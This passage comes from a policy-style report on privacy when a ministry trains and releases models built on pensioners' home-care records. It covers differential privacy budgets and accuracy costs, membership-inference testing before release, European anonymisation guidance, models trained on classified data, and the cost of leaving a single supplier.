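Clipping limits how much any one person's data can affect each training step, and added noise then hides whether that data was used. Choosing each batch at random also helps, because an attacker can't tell whether a given person's data was used in a given step.

The noise degrades large models most. Suppose a batch has 1,000 people and the clipping limit is 1, so the total of their contributions has a length of at most 1,000. If the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 1, its overall length is about the square root of the number of weights, which is 10 for a model with 100 weights and 1,000 for a model with a million. In the larger model, the noise is at least as long as the total of the contributions.

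Bigger batches help because the useful part of the total grows while the noise stays the same. But a bigger batch from the same pool selects each person more often, which increases the privacy loss from each step. Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, was trained on enough data to avoid this problem. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports batches of about 518,000 text sequences and 100,000 steps, with a total ε of at most 2. Given the size of the dataset, each sequence was used in only about four steps on average. By comparison, batches of 10,000 drawn from 700,000 pensioners would include each person once every 70 steps on average.

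### What counts as one person's data

A small ε can be misleading if it applies to each record and a person has many records. Suppose a hospital pool has 100 records per patient and a developer trains with ε = 0.1 per record. The privacy losses from one patient's records add up, so the guarantee for the patient is only ε = 10. An attacker who starts out 10% sure that the patient is in the data could become more than 99.9% sure.

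VaultGemma's ε of 2 covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, about a page or two of text. If one person's information fills five sequences, the limit for that person rises to 10. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and Sinha and colleagues count each repeat as a separate sequence. A page that appears seven times has a limit of 14 and a larger δ. Google also filtered certain personal information out of the data before training, but ε does not measure the effect of that filtering.

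In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In an earlier draft, which NIST says it revised to make the wording more precise, Near and Darais (2023) call protecting everything a person has contributed the safest default. They give the example of a customer who bought 610 of the 632 spiced coffees a stall sold in October. Protecting each sale hides whether the customer bought one coffee more or less, but somebody who knows about the other sales could still tell that the customer bought hundreds.

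A developer can protect the whole person by treating all their records as one unit and clipping them together, or by keeping at most ten records per person and adding enough noise to hide ten. Both options make the model less accurate. It may be unclear whom a free-text record is about, because a note about a pensioner can also describe their daughter's depression. This is another reason to leave the notes out.

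### One budget for several pilots

Every differentially private result from the same data gives an attacker a little more information. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of at most 1. Adding the values always gives a valid upper limit, and developers can often prove a lower one with accounting software.

The home-care ministry might decide that no pensioner's total ε may exceed 3. If each of the three developers releases one model at ε = 0.5, that uses 1.5. Eighteen monthly tables for the municipalities at 0.05 each use another 0.9. The remaining 0.6 would allow one retrained model, and then the ministry would have to stop releasing results from the pool. If it had instead given each developer a separate limit of 3, the total could have reached 9 with every developer within its limit.

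The ministry should keep this record of total privacy loss, because each developer sees only the loss from its own work. The airlock is the natural place for it, since staff there can enter the ε, the δ and the protected unit of every file they release. Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023) built a platform along similar lines, in which the people who control the data choose ε using an indicator of the risk to individuals. Analysts get a separate indication of how useful the results will be.

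A developer who trains thirty versions of a model and submits the best one has used the data thirty times. Ganesh and colleagues note that researchers and companies commonly leave out the privacy loss from choosing settings. Privacy loss must also be tracked for the people in the data, not for each copy of it. If the ministry deletes the pool and exports the same 700,000 records for a new pilot, the loss from the first pilot still counts because its models are still in circulation.

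The ministry can make the privacy budget last longer by giving each developer data on a different third of the pensioners. Each pensioner's data then contributes to only one model, so each model can use the full budget for its own group. However, each developer has data on only about 233,000 people to train with.

Organisations that publish results for years often renew the privacy budget every month or year, so there is no fixed limit on a person's total exposure. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* finds that known attacks do not seem immediately applicable to these long-running releases, but treats the actual risk as an open question. A ministry that plans a series of pilots would do better to set one total budget at the start and publicly announce any increase.

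### What it costs in accuracy

VaultGemma is a good test because Google also has ordinary models of the same family. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma (ε ≤ 2) | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
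| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's developers conclude that private training is roughly five years behind ordinary training. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and looked for exact or near copies of the next 50. They found none, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had reproduced some. The test would miss a fact that the model put in other words.

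A model trained with differential privacy also makes up more. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and measured what share of their statements the real articles supported. On science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma, which is differentially private, and 50.4% for Gemma 3, which is not. GPT-2 reached 39.1%, although OpenAI trained it before the articles existed.

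They also fine-tuned an older open model, GPT-J, on new articles. On AI topics, it scored 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. After private fine-tuning, it scored 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at the stricter setting it learned nothing measurable from the new articles. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each fact appeared. With ε = 30, the model learned only the facts that appeared 60 times in each of the 15 passes through the data. With ε of 13 or less, it learned none of them. The dataset was tiny, and a larger one would need less noise for the same ε, so these thresholds would not carry over to a national pool. But the general pattern would, because differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect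 the model, and strong protection therefore prevents it from reliably learning a fact found only in that record. A ministry that wants a chatbot to give individual clients' details should have it look them up in the database rather than train it on them.

Results on medical data vary widely. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* collects such studies, including these:

| Data and measure | No privacy | Strict setting | Looser setting |
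|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, accuracy | 69% | about 43% (ε = 3) | 61% (ε = 10) |
| Health records, AUC | 80% | 66% (ε = 1) | 68% (ε = 10) |
| Tabular data, AUC | about 98% | 70% (ε = 1) | 92% (ε = 10) |
| Graphs derived from images, AUC | 98% | 95% (ε = 1) | 97% (ε = 10) |

AUC is the share of pairs in which a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, so guessing gives 50%. The figures come from different models and datasets, and some are noisy. In one study of tissue images, accuracy was 81% at ε = 2.9 and 78% at ε = 10, although the weaker privacy protection at ε = 10 should have allowed higher accuracy.

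The home-care score is a more favourable case. Near and Darais say that current methods work best for simple models and very large datasets, and the score is a small formula trained on 700,000 rows. Small groups will lose more accuracy than large ones, though. If a ministry publishes a count with ε = 1, the usual noise changes it by about 1 on average, whether the count is 20 or 20 million. That is an error of 5% for the small group and practically nothing for the large one. Developers should report accuracy separately for small groups, such as patients with a rare illness, before and after adding privacy protection.

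### Judging a supplier's claim

A supplier's claim that its model is differentially private is nearly meaningless without ε, δ and the protected unit. Two values of ε may not be comparable, because the same guarantee can be stated with different pairs of ε and δ. Near and Darais give an example that can appear as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 1 in 10²⁰. A supplier can choose the first pair to report a lower ε. Near and Darais recommend comparing claims at the same δ and publishing the original parameters so that others can repeat the conversion. They suggest 0.00001 as a reasonable common δ, which is fine for comparison but larger than 1 in 700,000.

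The ministry should also ask which data the privacy guarantee covers. Sinha and colleagues warn that if a company fine-tunes an ordinary model privately, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and the base model may already have memorised other people's details. Cyffers adds that some impressive research results come from pretraining on public data that overlaps with the supposedly private data. The same overlap could occur in a pilot if pensioners' records have been leaked or published.

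Near and Darais recommend using well-tested software libraries because small programming mistakes can undo the protection. A guarantee also covers only the results that went through the private procedure. If the ministry publishes an exact table from the same pool, the model's ε doesn't limit what the table reveals. The guarantee doesn't protect the raw records from theft either, so the ministry still needs the locked backups, separate keys and access limits.

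### How large an epsilon is worth having

Nobody has settled how small epsilon, the limit on privacy loss in differential privacy, needs to be. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a maximum. Near and Darais consider 1 or less a conservative choice that protects people well in most cases, but note that many real uses have values up to 20. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) gives 2.64 for Google's daily mobility reports during the pandemic and 17.14 for the 2020 US census file.

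Critics say that a model trained with a large ε can still be called differentially private but loses the protection. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the formal guarantee weakens as ε grows, and that some applications have used values above 50. The table of attackers' odds supports this, since a limit that lets an attacker go from 10% to 99.7% certainty gives very little protection.

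Developers answer that strict values of ε can make a model useless. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that with ε below 1, models of this kind typically do no better than guessing. Its designers chose about 13.4 and called the range from 10 to 15 a widely accepted "sweet spot" for federated learning. But they mainly wanted to stop a central server from reconstructing patients' exact data. At 13.4, the formula puts no useful limit on whether someone can tell that a patient was included in the training data.

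There is some evidence that even a large ε helps in practice. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) cites work by Lowy and colleagues in which an ε of 7 or more still gave adequate protection against existing membership attacks. This is because the formula assumes an attacker who knows nearly all of the training data, and few real attackers do. Cyffers also argues that the difficulty of choosing ε is no reason to prefer methods without one, because privacy risk is hard to judge with any method. Older techniques that make each person look like several others can fail when an organisation applies them twice to the same data, and they offer no way to add up the privacy loss.

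Both sides can be right, because the strength of the guarantee depends on ε. With ε around 1 per person, the guarantee itself is strong evidence that attacks will fail. With ε around 10, it is mostly a reason to hope they will, so the ministry needs to run attack tests before release, as it would for an ordinary model.

### Protecting only particular secrets

Ganesh and colleagues argue that differential privacy often protects more than an organisation needs. In their example, a trading company trains a coding assistant on its own programs. Employees may know that a secret trading method exists, but the assistant must not reproduce it. The company can therefore accept weaker protection against someone learning whether a particular program was in the training data, and concentrate on preventing them from reconstructing its contents.

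A secret with many possible values remains hard to guess even at a large ε. If an attacker starts with a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing a password, an ε of 16 raises it to about 0.1% at most. The same ε could make an attacker who was 10% sure of a diagnosis almost certain of it. Long secrets such as passwords and identity numbers can be protected with much less noise than yes-or-no facts.

Their method starts from a list of secrets and a limit on how likely an attacker may be to reconstruct each one. The program gives less weight to examples containing secrets that appear too often, and adds only as much noise as the limits require. To test it, they trained a small language model on 1.7 million scientific abstracts and treated 100,000 fairly rare words as the secrets. Compared with using every abstract equally, this weighting cut the necessary noise to about an eighth and the model's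 error by about 7.5%. They set the noise as if the dataset were ten times larger, so the absolute amounts are optimistic.

In another experiment, researchers trained language models with far less noise than a formal privacy guarantee would normally need. This sharply reduced word-for-word memorisation with minimal loss of quality. Much of the remaining memorisation was harmless, such as continuing "12345" with "6789". A developer for whom strict privacy is impractical can still reduce memorisation by clipping the gradients and adding a little noise.

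The argument for weaker limits depends on the organisation owning the secrets. Ganesh and colleagues contrast their trading company with a hospital, whose patients have their own interests and usually a legal right to strong protection. They also say that the hardest part of the method may be listing the secrets and finding every example that contains them. A defence ministry could use the method for radio codes or the names of its own projects. For soldiers' medical files or the home-care pool, where the secret is a single diagnosis with only two possible values, the ministry needs a small ε for each person, or a model whose weights it never releases.

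## Testing a model before it leaves the workspace

When a developer in the home-care programme asks to take a trained model out of the workspace, the ministry has to judge whether a recipient could extract pensioners' records from it. This is best done before release, while the ministry still holds the training data and knows whose records the developer used. Staff choose the recipients, screen the model with simple tests, attack it themselves, and then release it, restrict it or refuse the request.

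Secure workspaces are new to testing AI models before release. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reported that they had no mature process for this and relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate. A checker can see when a table cell describes only two people, but can't find that kind of disclosure by reading a model's weights.

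### Deciding who receives the model and in what form

The ministry should settle this first, because it determines what kind of attacker the test has to imitate:

| Recipient and form | What the tester should assume an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Ministry analysts, query service | Ask a limited number of logged questions |
| Forty municipalities, query service | Ask questions from many accounts and compare the answers with the municipalities' own client files |
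| The software company, weights | Ask unlimited questions, inspect the weights and keep the file for years |
| Anybody, published weights | All of this, with any outside information and with attacks that nobody has invented yet |

The best-known membership tests use only a model's answers, so they work much the same way whether the tester has the weights or only access to a query service. According to Brännvall and colleagues, theory suggests that someone who can see how well a model fits a record learns almost nothing more about membership from the weights. Weights do help with other attacks, however. In some cases, researchers have reconstructed a significant part of a classifier's training data from its weights, so a model that passes a membership test may still be unsafe to hand over as a file.

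For a query service, the tester should use the same answers that users will get. If municipalities see only "likely" or "unlikely" instead of "83%", each answer reveals less, but attackers can make up for this by asking more questions.

The risk also depends on what the recipient already knows. In 2022 the Swedish data protection authority examined a plan by two healthcare providers to train a model together without exchanging records. It could not rule out that the providers would gain access to each other's personal data, because each would hold the finished model and its own part of the training data. A municipality with files on its own clients is in a similar position. A recipient may also learn more later, for instance from another organisation's data breach, and by then the ministry cannot recall the weights.

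### Screening the model's type and settings

Findata, the Finnish authority that grants access to health and social data for research, requires anyone who wants to export a model to fill in a form first, according to Brännvall and colleagues. The form's 28 questions cover the model, its training data, performance, intended use and privacy protection, including whether anybody has tested the model against attacks. Findata then makes a risk-based assessment. Developers can answer such questions while they are still building the model, when it is easy to change.

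The British project GRAIMATTER, in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), asked that the workspace's own staff check every model and run simulated attacks on it before it leaves. It also advised against releasing types of model that contain training records, such as one that makes each prediction by looking up the most similar patients in a stored copy of the training table.

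GRAIMATTER also suggested comparing file sizes, since a model should be far smaller than its training data. A table of 700,000 pensioners with 50 fields of four characters takes up 140 megabytes, while a formula with 50 weights takes up less than a kilobyte. If the developer submits a 90-megabyte file for that formula, someone should check what else it contains.

Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, turned such checks into free software called SACRO-ML. One part warns developers before training if they choose settings that tend to make models reveal records. The other tests the finished model by attacking it.

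When a model is built from decision trees, staff can often tell from its settings alone whether it is likely to be risky. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, tried thousands of settings for three kinds of tree-based model on six datasets, most of them medical. Settings that were risky on one dataset were usually risky on the others, typically those that allowed deep trees, many trees or very small final groups. Simple rules learned from one set of intensive-care records picked out the riskiest fifth of settings on the other five datasets with an average accuracy of 91% to 95%, depending on the kind of model. Calling every setting safe would have been 80% accurate, but the rules missed few of the risky settings. Avoiding those settings reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. In one case the model's AUC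 fell by 0.005 while the attack's fell by 0.13.

They also borrowed three checks that statisticians apply to published tables and formulas:

- The training data should contain at least ten more records than the model has adjustable numbers.
- The model should not single out very small groups.
- It should not be completely certain about anybody. If a tree puts 40 pensioners in one final group and all 40 needed care, anyone who fits the description now knows something about each of them.

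Models that failed these checks were nearly always vulnerable when Preen and Smith attacked them. Many models that passed were vulnerable too, so a failed check can justify refusing to release a model, but the checks cannot show that a model is safe.

Neural networks are harder to screen in this way. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, looked for warning signs using measures calculated from the weights alone. Some of these measures tracked the success of attacks better than the usual sign, the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data. The study covered only simple networks trained on one image dataset and one tabular dataset, so the measures can at most help testers decide which models to attack first.

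Brännvall and colleagues leave open whether a very simple model needs an attack test. Their example is a hospital that releases a formula with a few weights, fitted to several thousand patients, that performs almost as well on new patients as on those. The question matters little for the home-care score, because a tester can attack a formula that small in an afternoon.

### Running the attack while the data is still there

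The strongest membership inference tests compare the model with others that the tester trains for the purpose. One of the best established, the likelihood ratio attack, goes roughly like this:

1. Before the developer starts, ministry staff set aside a random part of the pool. GRAIMATTER advises that the developers should never receive it.
2. When the developer's model is ready, the tester trains perhaps 64 reference models in the same way, each on a random half of all the records. Each pensioner is then in the training data of about half of them.
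3. For each pensioner, the tester compares the reference models that had the record with those that did not, and notes how confident each group is of the true outcome.
4. The tester looks at the developer's model. If its confidence is closer to that of the models that had the record, the tester flags the pensioner as a probable member.
5. The tester counts how many flagged people really were in the developer's training data and how many came from the part set aside.

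The 97-year-old man's averages were 0.90 with his record and 0.15 without it, so the tester raises a flag if the developer's model gives 0.88.

The random split matters because the two groups can otherwise differ in ways unrelated to the model. Das and colleagues, whom Brännvall and colleagues cite, examined eight published collections that researchers had used to test large models. In all eight, such differences let a method that did not use the model tell the two groups apart better than the attacks under study. A ministry that compares last year's patients with this year's may therefore be measuring the change in the patients.

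For a chatbot or a model that writes out medical histories, the tester also needs to run an extraction test using prompts an attacker could plausibly write.

### Scoring the attack

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well an attack can identify people in a model's training data. Suppose the tester has 1,000 people from the training data and 1,000 others. An attack that identifies ten people from the training data with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else will be right about 50.3% of the time. That is almost the same as guessing for everyone, even though ten people have lost their privacy.

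Testers set a very low false positive rate (FPR), such as one false alarm per thousand non-members, and report the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of members the attack still finds.

Neither number tells an attacker how far to trust a flag, because that also depends on how many candidates were in the data to begin with. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, use a formula for precision, the share of flagged people who really are members:

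precision = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Here *p* is the share of candidates who were in the training data. Suppose 10,000 soldiers in an army of 100,000 have been treated for trauma, and the defence ministry trains a model on their data, so *p* is 10%. The attack finds 1% of members, or 100 soldiers. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags 90 of the 90,000 others, so 100 of the 190 flags are right, a precision of about 53%. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.01%, the attack wrongly flags 9 soldiers and the precision rises to about 92%.

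| Share of candidates in the data | Precision with 0.1% false alarms | Precision with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |

Researchers usually test with equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the last row. This makes an attack look more reliable than it would be against a small group within a large population. But an attacker can narrow the candidates, for example to soldiers who spent months on sick leave after a deployment, and half of those may be members.

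The tester can also use the same scores to detect a faulty claim of differential privacy. With ε = 1 per person and a tiny δ, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the tester reliably finds 1% at that rate, the developer has made a mistake in the program or the calculation.

### What a failed attack proves

An attack may find nothing because the model reveals nothing, because the attack was weak, or because the tester tried too few records. Brännvall and colleagues argue that a release test should therefore come with a detection limit, as a laboratory test does.

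In one example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and the tester applies it to 1,000 training records. One flag is expected even if the model reveals nothing. Three or more would occur by chance 8% of the time, so the tester needs at least four to count as evidence of a leak. For a 95% chance of reaching four, about 0.67% of people in the data must be exposed if the test catches every exposed person, 1.35% if it catches half of them, and 6.8% if it catches a tenth.

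For the home-care pool, assuming an attack that catches everyone exposed and test records drawn at random, the limits are:

| Training records tested | Flags needed | Smallest exposed share the test reliably detects | The same share of 700,000 pensioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.67% | about 4,700 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 0.13% | about 900 |
| 100,000 | 118 | 0.036% | about 250 |

Even if an attack never raises a false alarm, testing it a limited number of times can't rule out a low success rate. If it fails in all 300 tries, its true success rate could still be 1%, because at that rate 300 failures in a row happen about 5% of the time. When every try fails, dividing three by the number of tries gives roughly the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. A supplier who reports "no successful attacks" should therefore also report the number of tries.

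In experiments with decision trees, Preen and Smith attacked about 73,600 combinations of data, model type and settings. At the strictest false alarm rate, only 97 results were clearly better than chance. Some of the other models may well have been safe, but three of the six datasets covered fewer than 2,000 people, too few to measure very rare false alarms.

It is also easy to run a weak attack without meaning to, and a supplier who wants a reassuring result can get one by using less computing time. In a study by Brännvall's own group, an attack on an image model found 12.9% of the training records at a 1% false alarm rate when it used 64 reference models. With eight reference models, one version of the attack found 9.2% and another found 2.7%. In an attack on a language model, Mattern and colleagues found 18.9% of training records when their reference model was trained on data from the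 same source, and 4.9% when it was trained on data from a similar one.

The tester can check how well an attack works by planting invented records, often called canaries, in the training data. If the ministry adds 200 invented pensioners with very unusual histories and the attack finds only 20 of them, its failure to find real people is weak evidence that they are safe. Developers have to know about the planted records, since 200 false histories could distort the predictions for a small group. Real people at risk may not resemble the invented ones, so an attack that finds most of the canaries could still miss them.

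### Reporting the most exposed people

An average score can hide a high risk to some of the people the test is meant to protect. Aerni and colleagues describe a case in which an attack identified 4% of the dataset at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. GRAIMATTER also warned against relying on average scores alone.

A model's test report should give separate results for the people most likely to stand out, such as the very old, patients with rare illnesses and people with unusually long records. Testing each of them reliably takes many repeated runs, which is easy for a small formula but requires too much computing power for a large language model.

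The people deciding whether to release a model need to know how it was tested as well as its score. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that the test report include the assumed attacker, the number of records, the detection limit, every earlier round of testing and the events that should trigger a new test. The tester should choose the attacks and the pass mark in advance, because someone who tries ten attacks and reports only one can usually find a good result. The tester should not work for the developer. In a regulatory sandbox, the developer and the authority could include the test in the plan they agree on. The Commission's November rules do not require this, and lawyers have yet to settle whether Article 59 of the AI Act covers a test of anonymity.

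### Whether these attacks are a real threat

Jebreel and colleagues think that all this testing exaggerates the danger. They reviewed 13 influential membership attacks on classifiers, in 61 pairings of attack and dataset, to see whether they would work in realistic conditions. Many studies had tested attacks under conditions that favoured the attacker. Of the 37 pairings with enough information, 27 used models that did at least ten percentage points worse on new data than on their training data. Of 50 pairings, 38 used models clearly less accurate than the best available. Only 16 of the 61 reached a precision of 95% when a tenth of the candidate records came from the training data. No attack met all the realistic conditions at once.

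Some researchers conclude that developers often give up accuracy for protection they do not need. In medicine, even a 1% drop in performance can harm patients with rare diseases.

The criticism of the experiments is convincing, but it does not settle the question for a ministry. The review treats any attack that needs two or more extra models as needing too much computation for a realistic attacker, however small the models are. That is sensible for a large neural network but wrong for the home-care formula. The 95% threshold is also generous to the developer, because an employer who is 53% sure that an applicant had treatment for trauma may hire somebody else. Jebreel and colleagues accept that uncertain results can give an attacker leads, though they think the uncertainty lets people plausibly deny what the leads suggest. The review also leaves out models that generate text or medical histories.

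They add that large, varied training sets protect people. FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) reports a Finnish and Japanese study that partly supports this. Models trained on more data were less vulnerable, but removing the vulnerability would have required impractically large datasets.

Both sides cite the finding that repeated attacks on similar models flag different people. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that any single flag is unreliable, so an attacker gains little. Brännvall and colleagues conclude that a tester who runs one attack will miss many of the people at risk. Both can be correct, because an attacker has to be right about a particular person, while the ministry has to find everyone who might be exposed. The ministry should use Jebreel and colleagues' review to judge how much harm a successful attack would do, not as a reason to skip the test. For a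 simple classifier that does as well on new data as on its training data, the review is a good argument against adding so much noise that the predictions suffer.

### When the pool covers everybody

Jebreel and colleagues make an exception for data that covers a whole population, as the home-care pool does. Normally, an attacker who finds a matching record cannot be sure whose it is, because someone outside the data might also match. If the pool includes everyone over 70, an attacker already knows that their 82-year-old neighbour is in it and can be certain that any record matching only her is hers.

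Suppose a decision tree sorts pensioners by district, age, sex and number of hospital stays, and one final group contains only one person, a 93-year-old woman. The model gives that group a 100% chance of home care. Neighbours who know her district, her age and roughly how often she has been in hospital can then learn that she needed care by making one query, without using any statistics.

Requiring 100 people in each group would protect her unless all 100 needed care, because the model would then reveal this about each of them. Jebreel and colleagues' condition is that everyone in the data who matches what the attacker knows has the same value for the secret. A group of 100 can meet this condition just as a group of one does. The ministry should look for groups whose members all have the same value, and either merge them with others or cap the predicted probability.

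Membership attacks also become useful again when an attacker knows that one version of a man's record must be in the data and tries all ten income bands. If all ten are equally likely, the chance *p* that a given version is in the data is 10%. With only two equally likely bands, *p* is 50%, and the attack from the table above would be right 91% of the time with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

None of the datasets in the review covered a whole population, so its evidence does not show how often such attacks succeed on whole-population data. For such data, the review recommends training on a random sample, replacing unusual values with invented ones and making sure that the model does not overfit. Training on a random half of the 700,000 pensioners would restore some doubt about who is in the data. It would also leave out about half of the patients with rare illnesses, and NHS England gave the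 loss of such patients as a reason for training Foresight on everybody.

### What the European regulators expect

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) sets a stricter standard than the review does. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it, directly or through queries, is insignificant for any person in the training data, taking into account the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, had argued that large language models do not store personal data.

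The EDPB accepts that a model for employees may need less testing than a public one. It also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the tester tried. A developer who cannot document effective measures may be in breach of the law for that reason alone.

Data is anonymous under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) if no one's record stands out as unique, no one can link records to other information about the same person, and no one can infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. If the data fails any of these criteria, the organisation has to examine further whether anyone is identifiable.

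The inference criterion matters most for models. If a model predicts that a woman of 85 with two falls will need care because other such women did, it has not disclosed anything about her under this criterion. The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference depends on her own record by producing the result with and without her data and comparing the two. Testers can use reference models to make this comparison for many records.

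Under the draft, an organisation judging who might identify people can either assess what each recipient could realistically do or take the simpler, more cautious approach of ignoring differences between recipients. The first approach suits a query service for forty known municipalities, and the second suits published weights. A company that only processes the data on the ministry's behalf is not assessed separately, so data that is personal for the ministry is personal for the company too. The technology firm therefore could not call its backups anonymous just because it lacks the table of names.

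According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 30 October 2026, and the text may still change. In their reply, Brännvall and colleagues asked for guidance on how to validate a test, since the draft requires documentation of testing but does not explain how to design a test. The draft also does not mention differential privacy or secure workspaces.

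No practical attack test can show that the risk is insignificant for every person. Even 10,000 tries with no successes and no false alarms would still be consistent with a risk of 0.03%, or 210 of the 700,000 pensioners. The ministry will have to combine the test with other evidence, such as a small ε or a formula with too few weights to hold anyone's details.

### Releasing, restricting or refusing

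No regulator has set a pass mark, so the ministry has to write down its own before the test. It should compare that mark with the worst result consistent with the test, not with the measured result. If the limit is 0.1% of records and the tester found nothing in 1,000 tries, the true figure could still be as high as 0.3%, so the model has not yet passed.

Banking supervisors check a bank's risk model against 250 observations and sort the number of misses into three zones, because no single cut-off would reliably separate good models from bad ones. In the middle zone, the supervisor asks for more information before acting. A ministry with an unclear test result could do the same by ordering a larger test or one that uses a second kind of attack.

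A model that clearly passes can leave the workspace in the form that the ministry tested. If the ministry tested a query service with rounded answers, the result does not cover the weights or the unrounded scores. If a useful model still carries some risk, the ministry can offer restricted access by keeping the weights, admitting only named users, returning answers only in broad bands and limiting the total number of questions. It can also send the model back for retraining with fewer details or added noise, but the retrained model needs its own test.

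The ministry should refuse to release a model if it contains training records, if an attack reliably picks out individuals, or if the developer will not explain how they trained it. A model that fails may still be usable inside the workspace. Releasing a model that is not anonymous can be legal, but the recipient then holds personal data and needs a legal ground for it. Under the European Health Data Space, users may download only non-personal data, so the ministry would have to keep such a model inside the workspace.

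If a pensioner withdraws from the programme after the model's release and asks for his data to be deleted, an old report with one average score will contain almost no information about him. Removing his influence exactly means retraining at least part of the model. Quicker methods only adjust the weights, and Hayes and colleagues, cited by Brännvall and colleagues, found that common tests overestimate how well these methods work. With two recent methods, more than half of the people whose data remained became more exposed. The ministry can replace a model behind a query service with a retrained one, but not weights that others have already copied.

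### A model trained on classified records

The Pentagon reportedly plans to have AI models trained on classified data, which creates a problem the tests above were not designed for. In an ordinary archive, software checks a reader's clearance each time they open a document. Training mixes many documents into one set of weights, and nobody can attach a clearance to part of an answer. An analyst cleared for one operation could ask an ordinary question and get an answer that draws on reports about a different one.

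A membership test would address only part of the risk, because it shows whether a particular report was in the training data. The greater danger is that the model reveals a fact in different wording, which a search for copied passages would miss. Differential privacy for each document would not help much, because important facts tend to appear in many reports. With ε = 1 per document, the guarantee for a fact that appears in 50 reports weakens to ε = 50.

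A defence ministry could plant invented facts in each operation's files and have testers with the lowest clearance try to get the model to reveal them. The people who judge the answers would need the highest clearance, since nobody else could recognise a real secret. If the model passed, that would show only that these testers failed, and other users will have more time and ask different questions.

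The cautious rule is to classify the model at the level of its most secret source and admit only people cleared for all its sources. Few people are, so this makes the model less useful. The ministry could instead train a separate model for each group of users, at a higher cost and with less data for each. Or it could keep classified documents in the archive and let the model look them up under the user's own account, as the chatbot for care coordinators does.

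## Avoiding dependence on one supplier and ending the pilot

By the last month of the home-care pilot, forty municipalities plan visits with the scores, and the whole system that produces them runs on the technology firm's computers. The ministry can end the contract on the agreed day only if it can run the service elsewhere or do without it. That depends mostly on choices staff made in the first weeks, when leaving would have been easier.

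### How a cheap pilot becomes expensive to leave

Copying the data out is usually easier, and much cheaper, than replacing the programs and skills around it. If the supplier charges 5p for every gigabyte that leaves its cloud, moving 200 terabytes costs £10,000.

The firm's platform may store the joined table in a format that only its own software reads. The programs that clean, join and update the records may use commands that exist nowhere else, so leaving the platform means rewriting them. If a developer fine-tuned a model that the firm offers only as a service, the ministry may own the adjustments but cannot use them without the firm's base model. The firm may also hold the encryption keys. After eighteen months, the ministry's analysts know only the firm's tools.

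An invented estimate for the home-care programme might look like this:

| Part of the move | Cost |
|---|---|
| Copying the data out | £10,000 |
| Rewriting the pipeline and its links to the hospital and tax systems | £1,200,000 |
| Retuning and retesting the model | £590,000 |
| Training staff | £500,000 |
| Running the old and new services side by side | £700,000 |
| Total | £3,000,000 |

Suppose the next contract runs for three years and a rival offers the same service for £2 million a year. Including the £3 million cost of moving, the rival would cost the ministry £9 million. The technology firm could charge £2.9 million a year, or £8.7 million in total, and still be cheaper. In general, a supplier can exceed a rival's annual price by up to the cost of moving divided by the length of the contract in years before the customer would save money by leaving. In this example, that is £1 million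 a year.

This is also why suppliers offer pilots almost free. A firm that expects to collect up to £3 million extra later can afford to lose nearly that much now. The ministry should therefore add the cost of leaving to each bid when comparing them. If it thinks it will want to move, a £1 pilot that costs £3 million to leave is worse than a £1.2 million pilot that costs £800,000 to leave.

These estimates are rough, and the supplier usually knows the real figures better than the customer does. A competing supplier that badly wants the contract may also pay for part of the move.

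### Palantir and the NHS

The Federated Data Platform connects English hospitals' records on waiting lists, beds and operating theatres. It is a working system, not an AI pilot, but its supplier, the American software company Palantir, first came to the NHS through a cheap trial.

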